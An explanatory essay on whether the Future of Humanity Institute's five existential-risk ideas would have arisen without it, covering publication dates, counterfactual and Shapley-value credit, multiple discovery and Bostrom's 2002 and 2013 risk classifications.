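# Would the Future of Humanity Institute's ideas about existential risk have emerged without it?

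## The institute, the five ideas and what "without it" could mean

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the ways humanity might destroy them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its former staff and many admirers credit it with five ideas that are now common in discussions of global catastrophes: existential risk, astronomical waste, information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and the vulnerable world hypothesis. Some of that credit clearly belongs to the institute. Some belongs to Bostrom, who was writing on these subjects before he founded it, and some may belong to people who would have developed the same ideas anyway.

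### From three researchers to forty

James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, supplied the money for FHI. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small portion of it paid for FHI, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) puts Martin's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. The original grant covered three years, and Bostrom used it to hire three researchers.

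Extinction wasn't the institute's main subject at first. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement (drugs and other technologies that might make healthy people cleverer or longer-lived). Staff also felt they had to produce papers that ordinary academics would recognise as academic. Work on catastrophes developed alongside this, with a conference and an edited book in 2008, and artificial intelligence became a major focus from about 2011.

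Larger grants came after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became FHI's most important funder, granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023.

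The institute's growth matters for assigning credit, because "the institute" meant a handful of people when Bostrom drafted his paper on information hazards in 2009 and several dozen when he published the vulnerable world hypothesis ten years later.

### Who else was there, and who was not

Bostrom is Swedish, and studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans). Anders Sandberg, another Swede and a neuroscientist by training, was also a member. He started work at FHI in January 2006, stayed until it closed and wrote its final report. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, also joined FHI early. He helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good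 with given resources, and in 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the most important figure who never worked at FHI. He left high school to teach himself, and Ough (2025) describes him in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* as a fellow Extropian who often corresponded with Bostrom. Yudkowsky works on dangers from AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is not part of a university. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, five years before FHI.

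The rationalist forums around these people were first the mailing lists Extropians and SL4, and later the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The mailing lists can reasonably be treated as a control group, a place where the same ideas could have grown without the institute. The blogs can't, or at least not entirely, because Sandberg counts the launch of Overcoming Bias in November 2006 among FHI's own outreach, and LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias. Without the institute, the blogs might not have existed either.

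### Five ideas and their dates

In plain terms, the five ideas are these:

- An existential risk is a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.
- Astronomical waste is the potential good lost for each unit of time by which humanity delays settling space, though people often use the phrase loosely for the loss if settlement never happens.
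- An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information which may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.
- The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can carry it out alone, since the agent who most overrates it decides.
- The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default, unless the world is governed very differently.

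Most of the dates come from Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists his posts year by year, and his web page of selected papers, which has notes on some of the earlier drafts.

| Idea | Earliest known version | Publication | Authors and their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2001–2002 | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, March 2002 | Bostrom, lecturer at Yale |
| Astronomical waste | by 2003 | *Utilitas*, 2003 | Bostrom, British Academy postdoctoral fellow at Oxford |
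| Information hazards | draft of 2009 | *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, 2011 | Bostrom, director of FHI |
| Unilateralist's curse | by 2012 | *Social Epistemology*, 2016 | Bostrom and Sandberg of FHI, with Thomas Douglas |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | by 2019 | *Global Policy*, 2019 | Bostrom, director of FHI |

So existential risk and astronomical waste are older than the institute, and FHI cannot have been the cause of either. The date of the existential risk paper is secure. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, already treats threats that could "destroy the potential" of intelligent life as belonging in one category with extinction, and Oxford's own archive attaches a note to the paper saying that he was at Yale when it came out. (Ough's magazine history has him in Oxford by 2001, which doesn't fit the archive or the CV. Ough's later book says 2003.)

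The dates in the lower rows are less certain, because years can pass before a journal publishes a philosophy paper. For example, the main paper on the unilateralist's curse appeared in a journal in 2016, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2012 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, with the curse in its title. Colleagues were already building on the idea four years before the journal published the main paper.

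Publication delays can also hide work done before the institute existed, so a publication date between 2005 and 2024 is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it looks. Bostrom's paper "Infinite Ethics", on whether anyone can do good in an infinite universe, came out in 2011, but according to his own note a draft was available in 2003. No such early draft is on record for information hazards, the unilateralist's curse or the vulnerable world hypothesis.

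These dates all show when the ideas originated. The idea of existential risk was in an online transhumanist journal in 2002, but it had reached a much wider audience by 2021, when British prime minister Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice*, an FHI book, at the United Nations. Whether the institute popularized the idea is a separate question from whether it originated it.

### What the final report claims

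Sandberg's final report conflates these two matters in one place and separates them in others. In a section on FHI's legacy, he says that many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become commonplace and names a dozen, including existential risks, astronomical waste, information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Yet earlier he calls the astronomical waste paper "pre-FHI" and says that work on existential risk began in Bostrom's early papers. Another of the dozen is differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Sandberg's footnote traces it to Bostrom's 2002 paper, so it also dates from Bostrom's time at Yale.

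Exploratory engineering fails the same check, though here the earlier work was not Bostrom's. It is the practice of using established physics and engineering to work out what a machine could do before anyone is able to build it. Sandberg writes that Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for launching the idea of molecular nanotechnology, pioneered it at FHI. Drexler did pioneer it, but he joined FHI only in 2011, and Sandberg introduces him as already a pioneer of the method. His books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* date from 1986 and 1992. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) cites *Nanosystems* for the technology behind an estimate of how much computing a single star could power, so Bostrom was drawing on Drexler's exploratory engineering two years before FHI was founded and eight years before Drexler joined it.

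So at least four of the twelve concepts originated elsewhere. Oddly, the list omits the vulnerable world hypothesis, which fits the label much better and which Sandberg describes in another part of the report.

On existential risk specifically, Sandberg credits FHI with studying the subject systematically and building a field around it, and the dates in the table do not undermine that claim. He calls the report an oral history and warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. He also concedes that for many topics FHI "was not the only early actor", and that associates outside it often did most of the work of building up a field. FHI is more careful still on its closing web page, which marks the 2002 and 2003 papers "(pre-FHI)" and says only that the institute was "involved in the germination" of ideas such as existential risk.

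The most likely explanation for the list is that someone who worked at FHI for eighteen years saw no difference between Bostrom's ideas and the institute's. In his CV, however, Bostrom credits his own work with pioneering existential risk, the unilateralist's curse and the vulnerable world hypothesis. The distinction between his ideas and FHI's matters little for most purposes, but it is most of the difficulty in working out what would have happened without FHI.

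### Three different worlds without FHI

"Without FHI" can mean a world with no institute, a world with no Bostrom, or a world where the same people did their work without an Oxford affiliation. The table gives a different answer for each.

In the first scenario, Martin spends all his money on something else and everybody involved carries on with their careers. Existential risk and astronomical waste would be unaffected, since Bostrom had already published both. The other three ideas are in doubt, though perhaps not equally. Bostrom wrote the papers on information hazards and the vulnerable world hypothesis alone, and he wasn't about to leave academia. In 2005 he also took up a fellowship at another Oxford body that bore Martin's name, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization. Without FHI, he would have lost research time and the company of its researchers. FHI did not require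 its staff to teach, whereas an ordinary philosophy post would have. Running an institute also takes time, though, so the net loss is hard to guess. The unilateralist's curse seems to be in more doubt, because two of the three people who wrote the paper on it worked at FHI, and so did Armstrong, who was already extending the idea in 2012.

A world without Bostrom is a much harsher test. It has no FHI either, since he founded it, and his name is in every row of the table, so the dates can't show that any of the ideas would have emerged without him. Only evidence that somebody else had the same idea, or was close to it, can show that. There is some such evidence. For example, the astronomical waste paper opens with an estimate of lost lives that Bostrom took from a 2002 paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. MIRI and the older mailing lists would still exist in this world. Martin's gift might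 well have gone to Oxford too, since he already saw this as a make-or-break century for humanity. It could easily have paid for a group on human enhancement under Julian Savulescu, the Oxford philosopher through whom Bostrom heard about the money. That group would have looked quite like FHI in 2006, but probably very little like FHI in 2019.

"Without it" could also mean keeping Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord but removing Oxford. The idea of existential risk would still have emerged, because Bostrom published it from Yale, though Yale is also a famous university, so this doesn't show that he could have done without one. Astronomical waste is less certain. It owes nothing to FHI, but Bostrom wrote it on a fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty, published it under an Oxford affiliation, and thanked two Oxford moral philosophers, John Broome and Roger Crisp, for their comments. He may well have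 had the idea anyway, since he also thanked Ćirković and the economist Robin Hanson, who were not Oxford philosophers. But the dates no longer guarantee it, as they do when only FHI is removed.

Going by dates alone, two of the five ideas were certain to emerge without the institute and one without Oxford, but none was certain to emerge without Bostrom.

Losing Oxford would also have changed what kind of institute was possible. Bostrom made his case for funding to the university's development office, and someone outside the university would have had no such office. A privately funded group under Bostrom might have somewhat resembled MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked for years with no academic standing. Ough observes that when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began writing together, it symbolised the entry of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas into academia.

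Bostrom has worked outside Oxford since 2024, at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. His work there is close to useless as evidence of what he would have done without Oxford, because he took nineteen years of reputation with him.

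## How to measure credit for an idea that someone else might have had

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a standard for judging other people's discoveries that applies just as well to his own. He starts from a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. Bostrom's point is that a discoverer only moves information from a later date to an earlier one. The value of the discovery is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. If someone else would have proved a theorem two years later, the medallist's contribution is that the world has it two years sooner, which hardly matters in most of pure mathematics.

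Call the number of years by which an idea arrived early its lead time. In the simplest case, then:

credit = (yearly benefit × lead time) + any lasting difference in quality

The last term goes beyond the passage about the Fields Medal by covering cases where the rival's version would have been worse (or better) and would have stayed that way. One chapter earlier, Bostrom similarly argues that even if every important technology will eventually be developed, it still matters who develops it, when and in what context.

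Suppose an idea does 10 units of good a year and came out at the start of 2011, and a rival would otherwise have published the same idea five years later. The author's credit is 50 units. It stays at 50 however famous the idea becomes, because the world would have had it from 2016 anyway. If the rival's version would have been worth only 6 units a year, perhaps because its definition was too vague, the author earns another 4 units for every later year in which the world would have had only the weaker version, which brings the total to 90 by the start of 2026.

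| Without the author, the world gets | Credit for lead time | Credit for quality, 2016–2026 | Total by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an equal version in 2016 (10 a year) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| a weaker version in 2016 (6 a year) | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| a weaker version in 2016 that someone repairs in 2021 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| a better version in 2016 (12 a year) | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| no version at all | 150 | 0 | 150 |

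The row with the better version describes a case in which the original had already taken hold and kept the better one out. The author's credit then shrinks by 2 units a year and turns negative after 2041. If the idea does harm, credit is negative from the start. For example, bringing forward by five years an idea that does 10 units of damage a year adds 50 units of damage. Bostrom likewise warns that some technical problems in AI may be better left unsolved for now, because solving them would speed up machine intelligence more than methods of controlling it.

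The yearly benefit of having an idea earlier is rarely constant. Bostrom thinks an early solution is most valuable when people use it immediately, or when it supports further work that is itself urgent. If a paper appears five years before someone else would have had the idea, but nobody reads it during those years, the lead time has almost no value. He also compares a discovery with what else the discoverer could have been doing. That comparison matters a lot for deciding whether FHI was a good use of James Martin's money, but not for deciding whether its ideas would have emerged anyway.

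### How often two people have the same idea

The formula needs an estimate of when the rival would have turned up, and sociologists have been arguing about that for a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. They asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

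The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished when he died, which other scientists found again. On this view, singletons, or discoveries made only once, are the cases that need a special explanation. Merton also thought one great scientist could do the work of many lesser ones, which in the terms used here means that a genius supplies lead time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He also noted that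 scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the theory of multiple discovery.

Lemley takes much the same view of technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, and adds that true singletons often come from an accident or a botched experiment.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that they happen but not how often, because the lists leave out discoveries that only one person or team made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate, which is surprisingly low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a rate of roughly 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein model in a confidential database before they publish, more than one team independently worked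 out the structure of 2.9% of proteins. Among US patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% every year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%, and the average wait is 33 to 50 years. But important ideas attract more people. Proteins that several teams solved independently collected 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year, which is Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12% and the average wait to ten years. For an idea worth 10 units a year, the researcher's credit would then be 100 units, compared with 330 to 500 at the 2–3% rate.

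Clancy concludes that ideas are fragile when their importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. A 2002 classification of extinction risks, published in an online transhumanist journal, fits that description fairly well.

The Cold War is closer to an experiment, since it kept two groups of mathematicians partly apart for decades. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the barriers came down, it turned out that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems, work that plenty of very able Americans had failed to duplicate.

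There is no good list of singletons, discoveries that nobody else was close to making. General relativity is a plausible candidate, because the people who came closest to it were following Einstein's own work. Special relativity is not, since Einstein himself thought it was ripe for discovery in 1905. Singletons are very hard to confirm, because once a paper is out, anyone who might have had the same idea reads it and works on something else. The lack of a rival paper on information hazards after 2011 is therefore almost no evidence about whether someone else would have written one.

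### Why concepts may not behave like findings

Almost all of these numbers come from science and engineering, and there are several reasons to hesitate before using them for philosophy.

Structural biologists and their competitors know which proteins are still unsolved, but defining existential risk was not a known open problem that two teams could race to solve. A reader made a related point when commenting on Häggström (2014), *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, a Swedish mathematician's post about Bostrom's standard. Fermat's little theorem was not used in cryptography until centuries later, and the reader thought what counted in the end was that someone had posed an interesting new question. Merton's second condition, that enough investigators are paying attention to a problem, fails almost by definition when the contribution is to draw their attention to it.

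His first condition hardly applies either. Nobody could build an electric railway before there were electric motors, but someone could have written a paper in 1911 or in ancient Athens about how true information can do harm. Even ideas that need no new technology can still take a long time to appear. A stethoscope is basically a hollow tube, and doctors had listened to patients' bodies since antiquity, but René Laennec invented it only in 1816. Similarly, astronomers had used the Drake equation since 1961 to estimate the number of alien civilisations, usually by multiplying single best guesses. More than half a century passed before Sandberg, Drexler and Ord at FHI put in whole ranges of uncertainty instead and showed that an empty galaxy was not so surprising. When an idea has been available for a very long time and nobody has had it, the chance that somebody will have it in any given year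 is probably low.

Rival concepts also differ from each other more than rival findings do. A protein has one structure, so two competent teams will end up with nearly the same model. Later experiments will expose any errors in it, but no experiment will expose a badly drawn concept. Someone else's "existential risk" might have covered only extinction, and people might have used that version for decades. For philosophical ideas, then, the quality term in the formula could easily be larger than the lead-time term. Formal models are an exception, since two people who start from the same assumptions will derive the same result.

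In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives another reason to expect slow progress. He speculates that the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy and compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. But he was talking about the eternal problems of philosophy, which are harder than any of FHI's five ideas.

### When several people could have done it

Häggström finds Bostrom's standard wise on the whole, but a footnote to his post describes a case where it gives an odd answer. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day that another group announced a different proof. Suppose that, without either group, the proof would have taken ten more years. By Bostrom's standard, neither group deserves any credit, because the other's proof would have arrived that day anyway, even though together they brought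 the proof forward by ten years.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends measuring credit with a method from cooperative game theory. A person's Shapley value is the amount the total value rises when that person joins, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

Suppose A and B could each supply an idea worth 100 on their own. Without A, B would still supply it, so A's counterfactual credit is 0, and so is B's. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over the two orders in which they could arrive. Whoever comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50. Now suppose the idea needs both of them. Removing either one loses the whole 100, so each has a counterfactual credit of 100, and the two credits add up to twice what the idea is worth. The Shapley values are still 50 each, because whoever arrives second adds the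 full 100.

Shapley values always add up to the total and give equal shares to people who contribute equally, which makes them attractive for dividing credit. Sempere prefers them for making decisions as well. In one example, twenty people can either each do a separate project worth 10 or all join one project worth 100 that needs every one of them. People who want to maximize their counterfactual credit will choose the joint project, because each can claim 100, but the world then gets 100 units when it could have had 200. In another example, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and only the first release does damage, amounting to 10 million units. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units of it.

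But in the example of A and B, Shapley values give each person 50 whether or not the idea would have survived without them, so the shares can't show whether an idea would have survived without FHI. The shares also depend on how we count the contributors. If an idea needed both Bostrom and FHI, Bostrom's share is 50. If we count FHI as two essential contributors, Martin's money and Oxford's hospitality, his share drops to 33, though the history is the same.

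The most useful application is probably to jobs. In Sempere's example, an organisation creates a post worth 100 and has three equally good applicants. The organisation's counterfactual value is 100 and each applicant's is 0, while their Shapley values are 75 and about 8. On either measure, if several people could have done a piece of work at FHI, most of the credit goes to whoever created the position. If only Bostrom could have done it, he gets more of the credit.

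Counterfactual credit is the right measure for the three worlds without FHI, because it measures what would be missing from each. Shapley values are a useful check when counterfactual credit is zero for everybody.

### Five parts of an idea

So far "the idea" has been a single thing that someone either has or doesn't have. In practice different people often supply different parts of it, and at least five can come apart:

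- The thought is the bare insight, in whatever words.
- The name lets people refer to the insight, look it up and argue about it.
- The formal model or classification gives other people something they can apply to new cases.
- The argument that it matters gives people a reason to put it ahead of their other concerns.
- The audience consists of the people who take the idea up and are in a position to use it.

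*Superintelligence* is a good illustration, though it isn't one of the five ideas at issue. The thought that a machine might pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop it was more than fifty years old when the book was published. Bostrom's endnotes quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener making the point in 1960. I. J. Good, another mathematician, described the "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and by 1970 was calling for an association to deal with the dangers. By 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was writing about many of the main worries. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, describes his contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academia. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic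 books that came before. Bostrom added little to the thought, a good deal to the model and the argument, and an enormous amount to the audience.

Most of the parts are worth very little alone, so their values can't just be added up. Gregor Mendel had both the thought and the model of genetic inheritance in the 1860s, but hardly anyone took notice, and biologists had to find the same laws again in 1900. An idea starts to have an effect only when its last essential part is in place. If other people would have had the thought by 2005 and a name for it by 2008, but no serious audience until 2023, then 2023 is the date to put into the formula. So someone who contributes only the audience can still deserve a lot of credit, and finding an earlier thinker with the same thought doesn't settle who deserves it.

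### Hindsight

Precursors, meaning earlier texts that contain part or all of an idea, also tend to be too easy to find once one knows what to look for. Wiener's 1960 warning now reads like a summary of the problem of controlling advanced AI, but it took someone who already had that problem in mind to pick it out. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote in the first century BC that many kinds of creature must have died out because they couldn't feed themselves or reproduce, and that cunning, courage or speed had protected the survivors. This sounds like natural selection, but nobody thinks it made Darwin's work redundant.

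Three questions help to distinguish a real rival from someone who only mentioned the idea in passing. Did the earlier author state the general idea, or only an instance of it? Did the author, or any reader, draw the conclusions that people later drew from it? Was anyone still developing it when the later version appeared? A precursor who stated the general idea but fails the other two tests shows that the idea was possible, but gives little reason to think it was about to catch on.

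Hindsight can also make FHI seem more original than it was. A concept with a name and a standard citation looks as if it had one inventor, and authors who made the same point in other words don't turn up in a search for the name. Some of them may have written in economics or military planning, where a philosopher would be unlikely to look.

### AI as a deadline

Estimating when a rival would have appeared is mostly guesswork, but there is a limit to how late some of these ideas could have emerged. Once AI systems became very capable, people would have had to consider, even if no philosopher had written about it first, whether such systems could end human civilisation, whether to publish dangerous findings, and what to do when any one of several companies could release something the others thought unsafe.

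By 2026 the pressure was obvious even in mathematics, the field Bostrom had teased. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal that year and announced the same day that he was leaving for OpenAI. He told Scientific American that AI would surpass mathematicians at research "very shortly", and he hoped to mitigate the worst version of that future from inside the company.

If someone else would have had these ideas by 2026 at the latest, which is a generous assumption, the lead time for existential risk is at most 24 years, counting from 2002. The limit is 15 years from publication for information hazards, 14 years from the 2012 technical report for the unilateralist's curse, and seven years for the vulnerable world hypothesis. The 2026 date isn't wholly independent of Bostrom, however. Elon Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the following year, so without Bostrom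 the date might have been somewhat later.

Even a short head start can be very valuable when there is a deadline. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on the wiki page *Nick Bostrom*, says that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others deliberately started work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before there were any systems worth aligning. They feared that starting later might be too late, and hoped to give their successors a "vital head start". If they were right, a year of lead time in 2010 was worth much more than a year in a field without a deadline, such as metaphysics, though how much more depends on whether anybody used the time well.

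The deadline also applies to some parts of an idea more than others. Once AI became capable, people would certainly have thought that it might kill everyone, and they would have found an audience. They wouldn't necessarily have put AI in the same category as asteroids, engineered plagues and permanent tyranny. And they would have had very little new reason to calculate astronomical waste, the number of lives humanity loses by settling the stars a century late.

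## Existential risk and its classifications

Bostrom's 2002 paper starts with ordinary misfortunes, such as a stolen car, and works up to the end of humanity. Bostrom rates a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. The first two make a grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | You die in a car crash |
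| Local | One country has a recession | Genocide |
| Global | The ozone layer gets thinner | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers both death and the permanent loss of most of the potential to live as one would like, as when a person is imprisoned for life or a people is permanently enslaved. The definition of existential risk applies the same idea to humanity, so it includes both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential.

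The word "permanent" matters a lot here because humanity could recover from some global disasters. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be global but endurable. Bostrom thinks even the worst wars and plagues in history are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's (2024) history of the field, takes its title from that line.

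Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that yet, so he counts the test as the first man-made existential risk.

He gives several reasons for treating these risks as a separate category. Humanity normally learns to handle dangers by trial and error, but with these risks there would be no chance to learn from the first error. Nobody has seen such a disaster, so our institutions and sense of fear are probably badly suited to it. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whoever pays, so markets will supply too little of it. And if future generations count, the harm is many times larger.

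### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The paper then divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions depend on "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society in which technology has given people far greater abilities and much longer lives.

- A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. For example, someone releases self-replicating microscopic robots that eat the biosphere.
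- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil that are easy to reach, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild it.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One person's mind, copied onto a computer, might improve itself until it rules everybody else and arranges the world to suit its own tastes.
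- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Competition might favour minds that never spend anything on play or other "hobbies", until no other minds are left.

Bostrom lists eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off comes third, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. Asteroids come tenth. He thinks it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%.

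Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb for action called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, so the worst case is always extinction, and under maximin we should just enjoy ourselves while we can.

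Maxipok, oddly, treats all okay outcomes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and leads to a decent future, while another gives an 85% chance and leads to a future twice as good. Under maxipok, the first policy is better, although its expected value is 0.9 and the other's is 1.7 (counting disaster as 0 and the decent future as 1). One could reply that losing half of humanity's potential is a drastic loss, so the decent future isn't okay. But then the rule depends heavily on how much loss counts as "drastic", which the definition doesn't settle. Bostrom presents maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

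### What the 2013 version repaired

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the definition almost unchanged but replaced all four classes. He also added two larger scopes to the grid, one for risks affecting many generations and one for risks affecting nearly all of them. The new classes depend on "technological maturity", which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

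| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that it can't put right | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for ever | Other whimpers |

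A world government that blocks new technology for ever would be a case of permanent stagnation. If machines without conscious experiences replaced people and built a rich civilisation, that would be a flawed realisation. Hostile aliens might cause subsequent ruination.

The 2002 scheme had no place for slow extinction, one of the simplest ways a species can die out. If humanity dwindled away over several centuries because people had too few children, that wouldn't be a bang, which has to be relatively sudden. It wouldn't be a crunch either, because in a crunch human life continues, and the other two classes require posthumanity. The most straightforward repair in the 2013 scheme is that such a case counts as human extinction.

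The new classes also overlap less. In 2002 a badly programmed superintelligence appeared under both bangs and shrieks, and a footnote discussed whether it could also cause a crunch. In 2013 a scenario can be classified by first asking whether humanity reaches maturity. If it doesn't, the class depends on whether humanity is extinct or merely stuck, and if it does, on whether things were already doomed at that point. The table splits the whimpers because of this last distinction. If competition was bound from the start to destroy what we value, the later scheme treats the scenario as a flawed realisation.

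The revised scheme also depended less on transhumanism. Under the 2002 definitions, people who lived happily on Earth for a billion years without becoming posthuman would have suffered a crunch, which is hard to accept for anyone who doesn't want to be posthuman. Technological maturity only requires a civilisation to have certain capabilities, not to use them. This was at best a partial repair, because Bostrom still thinks permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

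He also abandoned the suggestion that delay might itself be an existential risk. The 2002 paper considers the view that a desirable future should include as many as possible of the people already alive. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would be a shriek if it took eighty years, because nearly everyone alive at the start would have died by then. Bostrom left the question open in 2002, but by 2013 he was describing a delay of several million years as "brief".

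Bostrom made these improvements as FHI's director, but they corrected a classification that already existed, and the definition needed almost no correction.

### From Palo Alto to a transhumanist journal

Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001, in Palo Alto, to a special-interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler co-founded Foresight, a nonprofit, to prepare the world for nanotechnology, so it was a natural audience for a talk about robots that could consume the biosphere. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom told Foresight that he had expanded the talk and wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. If Foresight had agreed, the idea of existential risk might have first appeared in a think tank's report on nanotechnology.

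On 12 May 2001, Bostrom announced a "presentable version" of the paper to the Extropians mailing list and said he would also present it at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin. The abstract in his post mentions threats to the survival of intelligent life and threats that could ruin civilisation's potential "for all time to come", so both halves of the definition were in place four years before FHI opened. The posted abstract doesn't mention nuclear war, which the published abstract gives as an example of a well-known threat.

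The post ends with the address of Yale's philosophy department, which also appears at the top of the version Bostrom published in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online transhumanist journal known until recently as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Publishing there would have done little to impress a philosophy hiring committee. The copy on Bostrom's website now has "Oxford University" under his name, which may help explain why people associate the paper with FHI.

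In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks the philosopher John Leslie, Robin Hanson, Milan Ćirković, Brian Atkins (a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI) and several nanotechnology experts for their comments. He also mentions discussions with the computer scientist Bill Joy, the Yale philosopher Keith DeRose and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. None of these people worked at Oxford. Several had already written about how humanity might end, and would have continued even if Bostrom had never sent them a draft.

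### Who already had which part

The idea that humanity might go extinct was already very old by 2001. Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was, according to Beard and Torres, the first non-fiction book about possible existential catastrophes. The journalist Jonathan Schell wrote about extinction through nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) covers dozens of threats, including asteroids, nanotechnology and physics experiments. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could each destroy humanity, and proposed giving up the most dangerous research.

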